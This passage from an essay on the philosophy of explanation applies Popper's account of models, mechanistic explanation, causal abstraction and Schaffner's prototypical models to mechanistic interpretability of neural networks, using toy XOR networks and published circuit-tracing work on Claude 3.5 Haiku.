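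The model includes no dates or measured positions, which would be among the particular conditions in a DN argument. Popper says the model replaces them completely because it builds in *typical* initial conditions. Something still has to move the balls, and asking what moves the real earth and moon leads to Newton's laws. In Popper's terms, universal laws "animate" the model, meaning they represent how its elements act on each other.

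Popper developed this view in "Models, Instruments, and Truth", a 1963 Harvard lecture published in 1994. Gorton (2006), in *Karl Popper and the Social Sciences*, explains that for Popper a model needs laws however detailed it is. Scientists can explain a law by modelling the mechanism behind it, and Popper encouraged them to, but the deeper model will need its own laws.

In some models the laws and the structure are easy to separate. Newton's laws would apply equally well to a solar system with different planets at different distances. Bohr's theory of the atom, by contrast, determines which positions an electron can occupy. Miller (2012), in *The Rationality Principle Idealized*, uses this contrast to explain why Popper was willing to call some models theories.

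The distinction between the two kinds of problem is less sharp than it looks. Notturno (2013) points out in *Truth, Rationality, and the Situation* that scientists now also use models to predict singular events. But Popper claimed only that one can do without a model for a singular event, and that a model is the easiest way to explain a type of event.

### People in a situation

Popper thought social scientists hardly ever know enough to explain or predict a singular event, such as the next rise in unemployment in the English Midlands. They can more often explain a type of event, such as the seasonal rise and fall of unemployment among builders. They do this by modelling a typical situation, a method Popper called situational analysis.

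Popper's example in the 1994 essay is a man named Richard crossing a street. The model contains the cars, the traffic signals, the rules of the road, Richard's aim of getting across and what he knows about the situation. It leaves out details such as whether he is humming Verdi, because it is supposed to apply to anyone in the same position.

The law that sets the model in motion is the rationality principle, which says that people act appropriately to their situation. Popper calls this principle "almost empty" and intends it to be. The model already includes people's aims and knowledge, so the principle adds only that they do what the model implies. Popper therefore thinks social scientists should put all their theoretical effort into describing the situation rather than into laws of psychology.

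Popper also thinks that the principle is false. He gives the example of a flustered driver who keeps trying to park where there is no space. But many apparent exceptions don't count. A man who jumps back from a car and collides with a cyclist has acted appropriately, given what he could see. Popper treats incompetent generals, neurotics and even madmen the same way, by reconstructing the situation as they saw it. Lagueux (1993) suggests in *Popper and the Rationality Principle* that the driver is different because he can see that the car won't fit.

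### Testing models that everyone knows to be false

An explanation that includes a false principle is itself false, however good the model. Popper also doubts that any model could be true, in physics or in social science, because a model has to omit and overemphasise a lot. In a passage Miller quotes, Popper says the Newtonian model of the solar system would be false even if Newton's laws were exactly right, because it treats planets as points and leaves out meteorites, cosmic dust and the pressure of sunlight.

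This makes models hard to test. A rough model's predictions will always contain some error, and it is difficult to tell whether that error comes from acceptable roughness or shows that the model is wrong. Popper proposes testing models against each other. Even if two competing models are both false, a test can sometimes show which is better.

When a model fails a test, researchers still have to decide what to blame, since the test applies to the model and the animating law together. In social science, Popper's policy is to blame the model and spare the rationality principle. Lagueux finds four arguments for this policy in the essay:

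- Researchers learn little from hearing that people sometimes act inappropriately, because they knew that already. They may learn something new by revising the model.
- The principle is close enough to the truth that a drastic failure is probably mostly the model's fault.
- Without the principle, researchers could assume whatever odd behaviour happened to fit the case.
- Rival models nearly all include the principle, so comparing them doesn't test it.

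### The conflict with falsifiability

Many readers have found it strange that Popper, of all people, recommends keeping a principle that he considers refuted. *Some Reflections on Popper's Approach to Rationality* (Ayala and Palacio-Vera, 2015) describes a dilemma that Nadeau based on a distinction drawn by Latsis. The principle is plainly false if it means that people act appropriately to their situation as it is. If it means that they act appropriately to the situation as they see it, nothing could refute it, because one can always attribute to someone a view of the situation that makes their action appropriate.

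Lagueux replies that Popper's claim about the principle is separate from his rule of method. The claim is that the principle is an empirical statement and is false, because it has occasional exceptions. The rule tells researchers which part of a failed theory to revise. Popper's preference for easily falsified hypotheses is also a rule of method, and no experiment could establish either rule.

This shows that Popper didn't contradict himself, but not that his rule is always a good one. Lagueux admits that if the principle is merely true of most actions, being "near the truth" is only a statistical reason not to revise it. In the case of the flustered driver, the description of the situation may be entirely accurate and the principle may be what failed, and following Popper's rule would then mean correcting the description when the principle was wrong.

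Miller reads the rationality principle as partly an idealisation, a deliberate simplification like a frictionless plane, and doesn't think "near the truth" means "true of most actions". Similarly, the Newtonian model is never exactly true, because it always leaves out the cosmic dust. Popper also denied that the principle says people act rationally in most cases. But he called it false because it isn't universally true, which sounds more like Lagueux's reading. Popper's text doesn't seem to settle which reading is right.

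### Closeness to the truth

Keeping a false assumption because it is useful also sounds like instrumentalism, the view that theories are only tools. Ayala and Palacio-Vera report that some critics accused Popper of instrumentalism. Popper replied that scientists can discuss which of several false models best approximates the truth. As Notturno puts it, predictions are the tools scientists use to find out which theory is closest to the truth.

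This defence works only if one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Popper tried to define this by comparing the true and false statements that follow from each theory. Roughly, A is closer to the truth than B if A has all of B's true consequences and no false consequences that B lacks, and does better than B on at least one of these counts. In the mid-1970s, Pavel Tichý showed that the definition doesn't work.

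We can see the problem by comparing the XOR network from earlier with two false models of it. One is the earlier approximation, OR ("output 1 if any input is on"), and the other is AND ("output 1 only if both inputs are on").

| x1 | x2 | Network | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

OR is right in three rows and AND in only one, so OR ought to be closer to the truth, but by Popper's definition it isn't. The statement "(0,1) gives 1 and (1,1) gives 1" is false and follows from OR but not from AND, so OR has a false consequence that AND lacks. Similarly, "(0,1) gives 0 or (1,1) gives 0" is true and follows from AND but not from OR.

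The argument works for any two false theories A and B. Because A is false, it has some false consequence f. If A has a true consequence t that B lacks, then "t and f" is a false consequence of A that B lacks. If A's only advantage is that it avoids some falsehood g that follows from B, then "g or not f" is a true consequence of B that A lacks. The definition therefore never ranks one false theory above another, although such ranking was its whole purpose.

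Popper accepted this result. Notturno replies that a formal definition was never needed, because the comparison is clear once one has a particular problem in mind. If the question is how the earth moves, and it moves around the sun in an ellipse, a model with a circular orbit is closer to the truth than one with a stationary earth. He compares models to maps. A map that wrongly puts Vienna's cathedral on the edge of the city is good enough to show that the cathedral is in Vienna, not Graz.

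That seems right for OR and AND, where one can count the correct rows. But the count depends on what one wants to know. For someone who cares only about the inputs (0,0) and (1,1), the two models are tied. Counting rows also compares only outputs, so it gives no way to decide which of two descriptions of the inside of a network is closer to the truth. A defender of circuits would need a way to decide this in order to make Popper's reply to the instrumentalist.

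### What animates a circuit

Popper drew his examples from astronomy and social science and didn't apply his account to interpretability, but his two kinds of problem have clear counterparts there. One can explain a single output, such as "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", by running the arithmetic on that input, without a simplified model. A circuit is more useful for explaining the general pattern of subject-verb agreement. It replaces the exact words of a particular sentence with typical conditions, such as a plural subject, a singular noun after it and a place for a verb.

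A circuit diagram produces no output by itself, any more than the wooden moon moves by itself. One candidate for the law that sets it in motion is the network's own arithmetic, which is closer to Newton's laws than to the rationality principle because it is almost exactly true. The same arithmetic applies whatever the weights are, so everything specific to the task has to be in the circuit. Popper's policy of attributing wrong predictions to the model rather than the law then needs no special defence, because the arithmetic can't be the source of the error if the computer is working.

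But the arithmetic doesn't specify what to do about the parts the circuit omits. Miller uses Martin Jones's distinction between not mentioning something and representing it as absent. A circuit diagram doesn't mention the omitted parts, but anyone who runs the circuit has to substitute some number for what those parts would have sent it.

Suppose someone proposes that h1 alone produces the XOR network's output. If they set h2 to zero, the outputs for the four rows are 0, 1, 1 and 2, three of which are correct. If they set h2 to its average over the four rows, 0.25, the outputs are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, none of which are correct. These are different models in Popper's sense, even though the diagram is the same. The choice of replacement values is part of the model, and a test may fail because of that choice.

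The other candidate is the assumption that the network acts suitably for its training objective, meaning that it gives whatever output would keep the loss low, given the information available to it. The explanation of "are" would then be roughly that verbs in the training text nearly always agree with their subjects and the number of the subject is available in the activations, so "are" is a suitable output. This is a situational analysis in which the objective replaces Richard's aim and the available information replaces his knowledge.

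Like the rationality principle, this assumption is almost empty, and it is strictly false because networks make mistakes. It also faces Nadeau's dilemma. If the network favours "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", someone can always say that the subject's number wasn't available to it in that sentence. Researchers can partly check this by testing whether a probe can read the number from the activations. Without such a check, the assumption explains every possible output equally well.

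There is also less reason to think the assumption is close to the truth. Training lowers the loss only on the training data, so the assumption should hold fairly well for similar inputs but may fail badly on very different ones. People often most want an explanation of what a network does with those very different inputs.

The two candidates also lead to different kinds of explanation. Popper didn't think that situational analysis describes what goes on in people's heads. Economists assume that businesses maximise profit, and he denied that surveys in which business people reported other motives necessarily counted against the theory. Similarly, an explanation based on suitability could be good whatever the network's internal parts turned out to be. Someone who proposes a circuit makes a claim about those parts, so the arithmetic has to animate the circuit. It is easy to confuse the two kinds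 of explanation, for example by saying that a component is there to track the subject because a well-trained network would need something that does.

### Comparing rival circuits

Suppose a circuit reproduces, say, 90% of a network's behaviour on some task. The missing 10% could be harmless approximation error or a sign that the circuit is wrong, and researchers can't tell which from the figure alone. If Popper is right about testing, they also need to compare the circuit with at least one rival for the same type of prompt, treating the parts each circuit omits in the same way.

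They also need cases in which the rival models make different predictions. Suppose one model has the verb agree with the subject and another has it agree with the nearest noun. Both predict a plural verb after "The keys to the cabinets", but the second predicts a singular verb after "The keys to the cabinet". Both models would score high on a test set made up mostly of sentences like the first.

Sometimes rivals agree about every output on the task. Here is another way to compute XOR:

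k1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

k2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = k1 + k2

This rival gives the right output in all four rows, so no test on those rows could show that it is the wrong model of the original network. An unusual input such as (0.5, 0.5) can show this, because the original network outputs 1 and the rival outputs 0. Ablation, which means removing or overwriting an internal part, can also separate them. For the input (1,1), removing h2 from the original network changes its output from 0 to 2. In the rival, k1 and k2 are both already 0 for that input, so removing either changes nothing. If the rival were the right model of the original network, removing a hidden unit would not change the output for (1,1).

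After a failed test, researchers can also save a circuit by narrowing what it is supposed to explain. If it fails on questions, they can say that it was only ever a circuit for statements. Sometimes that is a real discovery about the network, but it can also be the kind of ad hoc repair that Popper objected to. The narrower claim should at least make a new prediction, for instance that a different set of parts handles agreement in questions.

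Even a circuit that outperforms all the alternatives is only the best of those researchers have proposed. In the XOR example, one of the two candidates was exactly right. For a large language model, all the candidates are simplifications, and the best one may rank first only because the others are poor.

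## The mechanistic view: showing the parts and what they do

Someone who proposes a circuit names some parts of a network and describes what each contributes. Philosophers called the new mechanists think that much of science, especially neuroscience, explains things this way. They look for the organisation that distinguishes a working system from a heap of the same parts. The covering-law view gave no way to find that organisation in a trained network.

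### Entities, activities and organisation

Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* ("XAI" means explainable AI) summarises the new mechanists' account and applies it to neural networks. In 2000 Machamer, Darden and Craver characterised mechanisms by their entities, which are parts with properties such as location and structure, and their activities, which are what the parts do to bring about change. A mechanism also has starting and finishing conditions, and its parts produce the phenomenon only because of how they are organised. To explain how a heart moves blood, one would describe its chambers, valves and muscles, what each does during a beat, and how they connect. Bechtel and Abrahamsen call this "explaining why by explaining how".

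In the toy XOR network, the entities are the hidden units, their activity is adding up inputs and setting negative sums to zero, and the organisation is the wiring, including the weight of −2 on the second unit. When both inputs are on, the second unit cancels the first. For a mechanist, this cancellation is most of the explanation, whereas on the covering-law view it was only a comment on the derivation.

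Mechanisms have levels, because a part of one mechanism can itself be a mechanism, as muscle is in the heart. An explanation has to stop at some level. Machamer, Darden and Craver say that it stops at components that the field in question finds unproblematic, so the stopping point depends partly on who is asking. For a neural network, the arithmetic of a single unit would be an uncontroversial place to stop. In practice, researchers often stop at a higher level, that of features, which are much more controversial.

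### Taking a network apart and rebuilding it

Rabiza takes three steps from Bechtel's work. Decomposition splits a system into parts or its task into sub-tasks. Localisation identifies which part performs which sub-task. Recomposition, which is optional, builds a model from the parts to test whether they produce the phenomenon.

His best example of all three is a 2021 study by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI of units that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They grouped the units of the first five convolution layers into families, using pictures of what each unit responds to and of the weights between units. Filters for edges at particular angles feed units that respond to rough lines. These feed units for lines and slight curves, which feed the curve detectors. The team then set the weights of a blank network by hand to copy this arrangement and gave both networks the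 same artificial images. The handmade curve detectors responded much as the trained ones did.

Building a copy is an unusually good test, since the copy would probably have failed if the proposed mechanism were missing a part. The test shows that the mechanism can produce the responses. The evidence that InceptionV1 produces them in the same way comes from the weights the team traced.

Rabiza's other example is the 2023 work of Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic on a small language model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of 512 neurons and got more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, Hebrew text and legal language. A human judge who didn't know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. This work is mainly decomposition, since it identifies the parts and what each responds to but shows little about how they work together.

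The number of features also depends on the dictionary size, which the researchers choose, and a larger dictionary gives finer features. Rabiza counts this as an advantage because different people need different amounts of detail. But it is awkward for the view that researchers are discovering parts that already exist, as they do with a heart, which has four valves however closely one looks.

### A definition of mechanistic interpretability

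Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the field's explanations must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

"Model-level" means that the explanation is about the network, not the software around it. It should explain why a language model gave "are" a high probability, not why the program then sampled a particular token. The condition excludes explanations that rely on the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the condition reflects how the field happened to develop. It also limits what the field can explain, because studying any one network may not be enough to understand the behaviour of a system that combines several models and outside tools.

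An ontic explanation refers to real entities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a counterexample in which someone explains a pen's fall from a desk by saying that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation describes a chain of causes, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. An interpretability explanation would fail in the same way if it described a circuit made of features that the network doesn't have.

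A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" cites something real but gives no steps. Nor is it enough to say that a metal rod got longer because metals expand when heated. One has to add that the atoms vibrate more vigorously and so move further apart on average. Hempel was happy to explain a longer copper rod with the law alone, so the two views clearly disagree here. (Whether anything inside a network is a genuine cause is a separate dispute.)

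A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong. For instance, a proposed circuit for subject-verb agreement should let researchers predict what happens when they remove one of its parts.

### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract. A network that does well on new data must have learned regularities in its training data, so it should have some internal structure that researchers can describe much more briefly than by listing its outputs. They call the ideal description of this structure the network's "ur-explanation".

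It is odd to call something an explanation when nobody has stated it, and Páez objected that the similar view of Erasmus and colleagues was trivial. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that a trained network has structure worth describing, not just that its arithmetic produces its output. That claim could be false, and they accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb. They agree that a full record of the arithmetic is always available and even amounts to a proof of the output, but they think it is usually a poor explanation because it is so long and doesn't mention the concepts the network has learned.

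The ur-explanation consists of computations over representations, so it needs a criterion for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The criterion used here comes from Harding and has three conditions. First, the activations must carry information about the property, which is what probing for grammatical number tested in the earlier example. Second, the network must use that information, which is what erasing grammatical number tested. Third, it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. If researchers copy the activations for a plural subject into a sentence with a singular one, the network should become more likely to treat the subject as plural.

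Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful, over a given set of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the network's activations at that layer. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation's outputs match the network's.

The rival XOR network from the discussion of Popper outputs the sum of k1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and k2 = ReLU(x2 − x1). As an explanation of the original network, it is behaviourally faithful on the four rows of the table, since its outputs match. But it isn't explanatorily faithful, because its hidden units are 0 and 0 for the input (1,1), while the original's are 2 and 1.

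An explanation can match a unit's activations on every tested input and still be wrong about how the unit computes them. Suppose someone says that h2 multiplies its inputs. The product x1·x2 equals h2 in all four rows, but the unit actually adds and clips. For (0.5, 0.5), the product is 0.25 and h2 is 0. Elsewhere in the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi do say that an explanation's causal structure should match the network's at every step. Researchers need to intervene on the network to check that.

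### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction makes this idea precise. Let L be the network and H a simpler causal model. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the model, and a map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the model. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every input x and every intervention i in some chosen set,

τ(L_i(x)) = H_ω(i)(τ(x))

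Here L_i(x) is the state the network ends up in when it runs on x under intervention i. The equation means that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same state as translating first and then intervening on the simple model. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), work on circuits usually relies on a version called constructive abstraction, in which researchers sort the network's variables into groups and assign each group to one variable of the simple model.

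A natural simple model of the toy network is "on if any input is on, but not both". It has a variable ANY, a variable BOTH, and an output OUT that is 1 when ANY is 1 and BOTH is 0. The translation sets ANY to 1 if h1 is positive, BOTH to 1 if h2 is positive, and OUT to 1 if y is positive.

As in the earlier ablation, setting h2 to 0 for the input (1,1) changes the network's output from 0 to 2, which translates as OUT = 1. The matching intervention in the simple model sets BOTH to 0. ANY is still 1, so OUT is also 1. The next table covers every combination of the values that the hidden units take in the original four rows.

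| h1 | h2 | y | y translated | ANY | BOTH | OUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The fourth and seventh columns agree throughout, so the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network for these interventions, but not for all interventions. If h2 is set to 0.75, the output is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 when one input is on and 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 when both are. The simple model can't reproduce this difference, because ANY is 1 in both cases and BOTH is set to the same value in each. So "any but not both" correctly describes the mechanism only over a certain range, as is probably true of most verbal descriptions of mechanisms.

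The same simple model is not a causal abstraction of the rival network, however one assigns the hidden units. In the rival, k1 and k2 are both 0 for (0,0) and for (1,1). ANY has to be 0 for (0,0) and 1 for (1,1), so no function of k1 and k2 can equal ANY. The rival instead fits the model "only the first or only the second". The original network can't fit that model because its hidden units have the same values for (0,1) and (1,0). Causal abstraction thus distinguishes two mechanisms that have identical outputs on the task, although in large networks the condition can be too easy to satisfy if the choice of τ isn't restricted enough.

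### Replacing part of a language model

Nobody knows in advance which variables to look for in a real language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Anthropic that first learns a set of candidate parts and then traces how they interact on one prompt.

A typical layer of a language model has two components. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position. The method keeps attention unchanged and replaces the MLPs with a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it imitates a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations. Each of the cross-layer transcoder's features reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and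 all later ones. Training reduces the transcoder's squared prediction error and penalises having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

The result is a replacement model. The best version for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. To exclude trivial cases, Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would presumably be higher on ordinary text.

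To study a particular prompt, researchers build a local replacement model. They correct the transcoder's prediction for each MLP by adding an error term, which is the difference between the MLP's actual output and the prediction. They also fix the attention patterns, and the denominators the network uses to rescale activations, at their values for that prompt. The local model then matches the original's activations and outputs exactly, but only because of the error terms. Suppose a substitute for h2 in the toy network gave 0.9 instead of 1 for the input (1,1). Adding an error term of 0.1 would restore the correct output, but that term would work only for that input, and nobody would know where it came from.

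The last step is to draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likely outputs. An edge from one feature to another has the value

A = a·w

where a is the activation of the first feature and w is the weight between them in the local model. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, before the feature applies its threshold. In the toy network, with the input (1,1), the edge from h1 to y is 2·1 = 2 and the edge from h2 to y is 1·(−2) = −2, which add up to 0. With the input (0,0), both edges are 0. The output is the same, but the graphs show that in one case two contributions cancelled and in the other there was nothing to cancel.

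Real graphs can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes, which typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then group related features by hand into "supernodes". Even so, some of the influence on the output starts at error terms rather than at the prompt. For a sentence about interviews with a patent examiner, they could trace 61% of the influence on the output all the way back to the prompt's tokens. A more lenient measure, which gives credit for nodes that the graph partly explains, was 80%.

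### Checking the graph by intervention

One example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph shows several paths working in parallel. One path includes a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and this feature promotes answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and together the paths favour 95.

The graph describes the local replacement model, which might work differently from Haiku. So Ameisen and colleagues changed the features in Haiku itself, usually by setting them to the negative of their normal value. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path became inactive, while the size path mostly stayed active. Haiku then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, for 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The graph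 correctly showed which path the intervention would disturb, but it isn't precise enough to predict the answer.

Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention fixed during the interventions too, so a direct effect of one feature on another follows almost automatically from the weights. The interventions are a real test only of indirect effects. If the graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A is nearly certain to weaken B, but it may not weaken C. Ameisen and colleagues also tended to choose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to push features well below zero to change the output.

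Their broader checks gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of ablating the first feature. They also perturbed the local model and the original network in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. Over many layers, the discrepancies grew considerably. The graphs thus seem fairly reliable about a feature's nearby effects and much less so about long chains of effects.

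In May 2025 Anthropic released software that draws these graphs for several open-weights models. The announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps a model took.

### Choosing between mechanisms

Two proposed mechanisms for the same model can conflict even when both seem valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* cites an example that Wu and colleagues noticed in 2024, involving two teams' explanations of a model on an algorithmic task. The paper proposes a list of virtues for deciding such cases, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

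The paper takes some of its explanatory virtues from Bayesian accounts of explanation, such as accuracy, which is the probability P(data | E) of the observed data given the explanation E. It takes consistency, simplicity, scope and fruitfulness from Thomas Kuhn. Fruitfulness is accuracy on data that wasn't available when the explanation was devised. The appeal to general laws comes from Hempel, and the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch. The paper treats being falsifiable and causal-mechanistic as essential. For choosing between explanations that meet both requirements, it considers simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues.

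An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) measures the complexity of E. This helps with a problem from the covering-law view. The deductive-nomological schema couldn't rule out an explanation that mentions the idle third unit, h3. But deleting h3 from the explanation makes it simpler and no less accurate, so the version with h3 isn't hard to vary.

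Another virtue, co-explanation, is supposed to measure how well an explanation ties several observations together:

log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) · … · P(xₙ | E)) ]

Suppose a theory says that the toy network computes either XOR or its opposite, each with probability 1/2. Each row of the table then has probability 1/2, so the product for four rows is 1/16. But the four rows together have probability 1/2, because either they all match XOR or none do. That is 8 times the product, so the theory's co-explanation is 3 bits. The theory that the network computes XOR gives each row, and all four together, a probability of 1, so its co-explanation is zero, although it is plainly the better theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that virtues can conflict, but a theory seems to score higher on this one for being uncertain.

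In practice they grade methods with a rubric and don't calculate these quantities. Most circuit diagrams don't assign probabilities to anything, so it is hard to see how one would calculate the quantities for them. Their grades are still informative. Circuits do well on accuracy and falsifiability but badly on unification, since researchers mostly study one circuit at a time and have no laws about which circuits to expect. Sparse autoencoders risk being ad hoc, because some of their features have little effect on what the network does next and researchers can always make the dictionary larger.

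Circuits also have their own standards. Besides reproducing the network's behaviour, a circuit should be minimal, with no unnecessary parts, and complete, meaning that it still behaves like the whole network when researchers remove the same parts from both. Suppose a network has a spare component that takes over when the main one fails. A circuit without the spare would reproduce the network's normal behaviour perfectly, but it would be incomplete, because removing the main component from both would disable the circuit but not the network.

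Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate a method called compact proofs most highly. It is partly a return to deduction, because researchers use a proposed mechanism to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. If they have understood the mechanism, the proof should be shorter than checking every input, or the bound should be closer to the real accuracy. The earlier derivation of the XOR table from the sum s = x1 + x2 is a small example, since it needs three cases instead of four. Nobody yet knows how to get informative proofs for much larger models.

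### Whether networks have parts

The philosopher Kathleen Creel doubts that decomposing a deep network would help explain it. A map of a program's components is useful when their number is manageable and each does something recognisable. But she wrote in 2020 that the neurons of a deep network are tiny, simple and extremely numerous. Rabiza replies that researchers have since found better units than neurons, namely circuits and features.

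That answers the objection about neurons, but it is less clear that features are the right parts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features were active on fewer of the prompts as the transcoder got larger. Haiku may well have a component for saying "during" that the transcoder has split up. But then the supernodes in the published graphs, which group related features, are partly the researchers' own work, and the mechanist needs parts that belong to the network.

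The choice of transcoder can also change the organisation that the graph shows. For a prompt asking which country goes with Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph from their cross-layer transcoder with one from transcoders that each cover a single layer. The single-layer version showed a long chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer version absorbed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer and showed no mutual reinforcement. They note that the shorter graph is easier to read but may be unfaithful to the model. If the reinforcement does happen in the model, the shorter graph is wrong about the mechanism, which matters to a mechanist even if someone who only wants predictions could still use it.

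A stricter mechanist might object that a neural network isn't a mechanism. Carl Craver holds that a complete mechanistic explanation includes every causally relevant part, down to the structural details. But neural networks are normally matrix calculations on a chip, and no piece of the chip corresponds to a particular neuron. Rabiza concedes that explanations of networks fall short of Craver's standard. He calls them mechanism sketches, which leave out some structural detail on purpose, and argues that one can define the parts of a computing system by their functions, like the tape and the read-write head of a Turing machine. This seems reasonable for most questions about networks. The chip matters in explaining why a self-driving car recognised a pedestrian too slowly, but usually not in explaining why it mistook the pedestrian for a lamp post.

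A network may also have good parts that nobody can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a network relies on but that people couldn't grasp even with help. They conjecture that there are few or none, but say they have no argument for this yet. If they are wrong, the new mechanists' account could still be true of networks, but the explanations would be useless to people.

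### Gaps in the chain

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a causal chain without unexplained gaps, but attribution graphs have several kinds of gap, including error terms. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled wording, it refused. Nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to one earlier word rather than another. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", a language model will usually continue with "Sally". The graph shows that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, but not that the model attended to the earlier one because it also followed "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the label of the second option but left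 out how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

The graphs also show only active features, but sometimes the explanation is that a feature was inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why it made up an answer about an unfamiliar person would require explaining why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but by default they don't appear in the graph.

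The ban on gaps makes more sense as an ideal that explanations can approach, as Rabiza's sketches would, than as a strict requirement. A strict ban would mean that none of these graphs is a mechanistic explanation, and probably that hardly any published circuit is either. How close a graph comes to the ideal depends on the question as well as on the size of the gaps. For someone who wants to know why Haiku's sum ended in 5, an error term on the path that estimates the size of the sum hardly matters. In the multiple-choice case, the missing step was what needed explaining. We therefore can't tell from a score such as 61% whether a graph explains an output, because the answer might be in the other 39%.

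## Schaffner: families of similar mechanisms instead of general laws

A researcher can explain exactly how one network adds two numbers and still not know what to expect of another network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated circuits lower for this lack of unification. Biologists also study mechanisms in particular organisms, but their textbooks cover thousands of species. Kenneth Schaffner, a philosopher of science with a medical degree, tried to explain how they do this with so few general laws.

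### The Euclidean Ideal

Schaffner, in *Theories, Models, and Equations in Systems Biology*, uses the name "Euclidean Ideal" for the view that a scientific theory should resemble Euclid's geometry, with everything deduced from a few precise axioms. Newton's theory of gravitation comes close. The biologists Conrad Waddington and Ludwig von Bertalanffy hoped for such general theories in biology, and a few exist. One can write population genetics as a set of axioms, for example. But Schaffner thinks these are exceptions, and that theories in immunology, physiology or neuroscience look quite different. Schaffner (1969), in *Theories and explanations in biology*, had already warned against always expecting to trace many biological phenomena back to a few basic principles.

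He describes the typical biomedical theory as "a structure of overlapping interlevel causal temporal prototypical models". Each adjective needs some explanation.

A prototypical model is an idealised standard case that real organisms match to varying degrees. An example is the *lac* operon, the genetic switch that lets the bacterium *E. coli* digest lactose when it is available.

The models in a theory overlap in many features, though perhaps no feature is common to all of them. For example, some strains of *E. coli* have mutant versions of the switch. Lemoine (2014), in *Trois conceptions sémantiques des théories en médecine*, explains that Schaffner counts such variation as part of the theory, not as interference to be ignored. One could still write axioms for such a theory, but they would have to cover too many variants to be useful.

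An interlevel model combines parts of very different sizes, such as a worm's head, a neuron in the head and the ions that cross the neuron's membrane. Such models are causal and temporal because they describe sequences of events in which earlier events bring about later ones, either always or with some probability. Schaffner distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from poor fit, since a deterministic model may still match a particular animal only roughly.

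Schaffner calls these theories "of the middle range", a phrase from the sociologist Robert Merton. They are broader than summaries of data but narrower than Newton's theory. They also mostly concern medium-sized things, such as cells and organs, rather than single enzymes or whole evolving populations.

The toy network belongs to a small family of this sort. If s is the number of inputs that are on, its output is ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1). Here are two relatives with three inputs each:

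y = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(s − 2)

y = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2)

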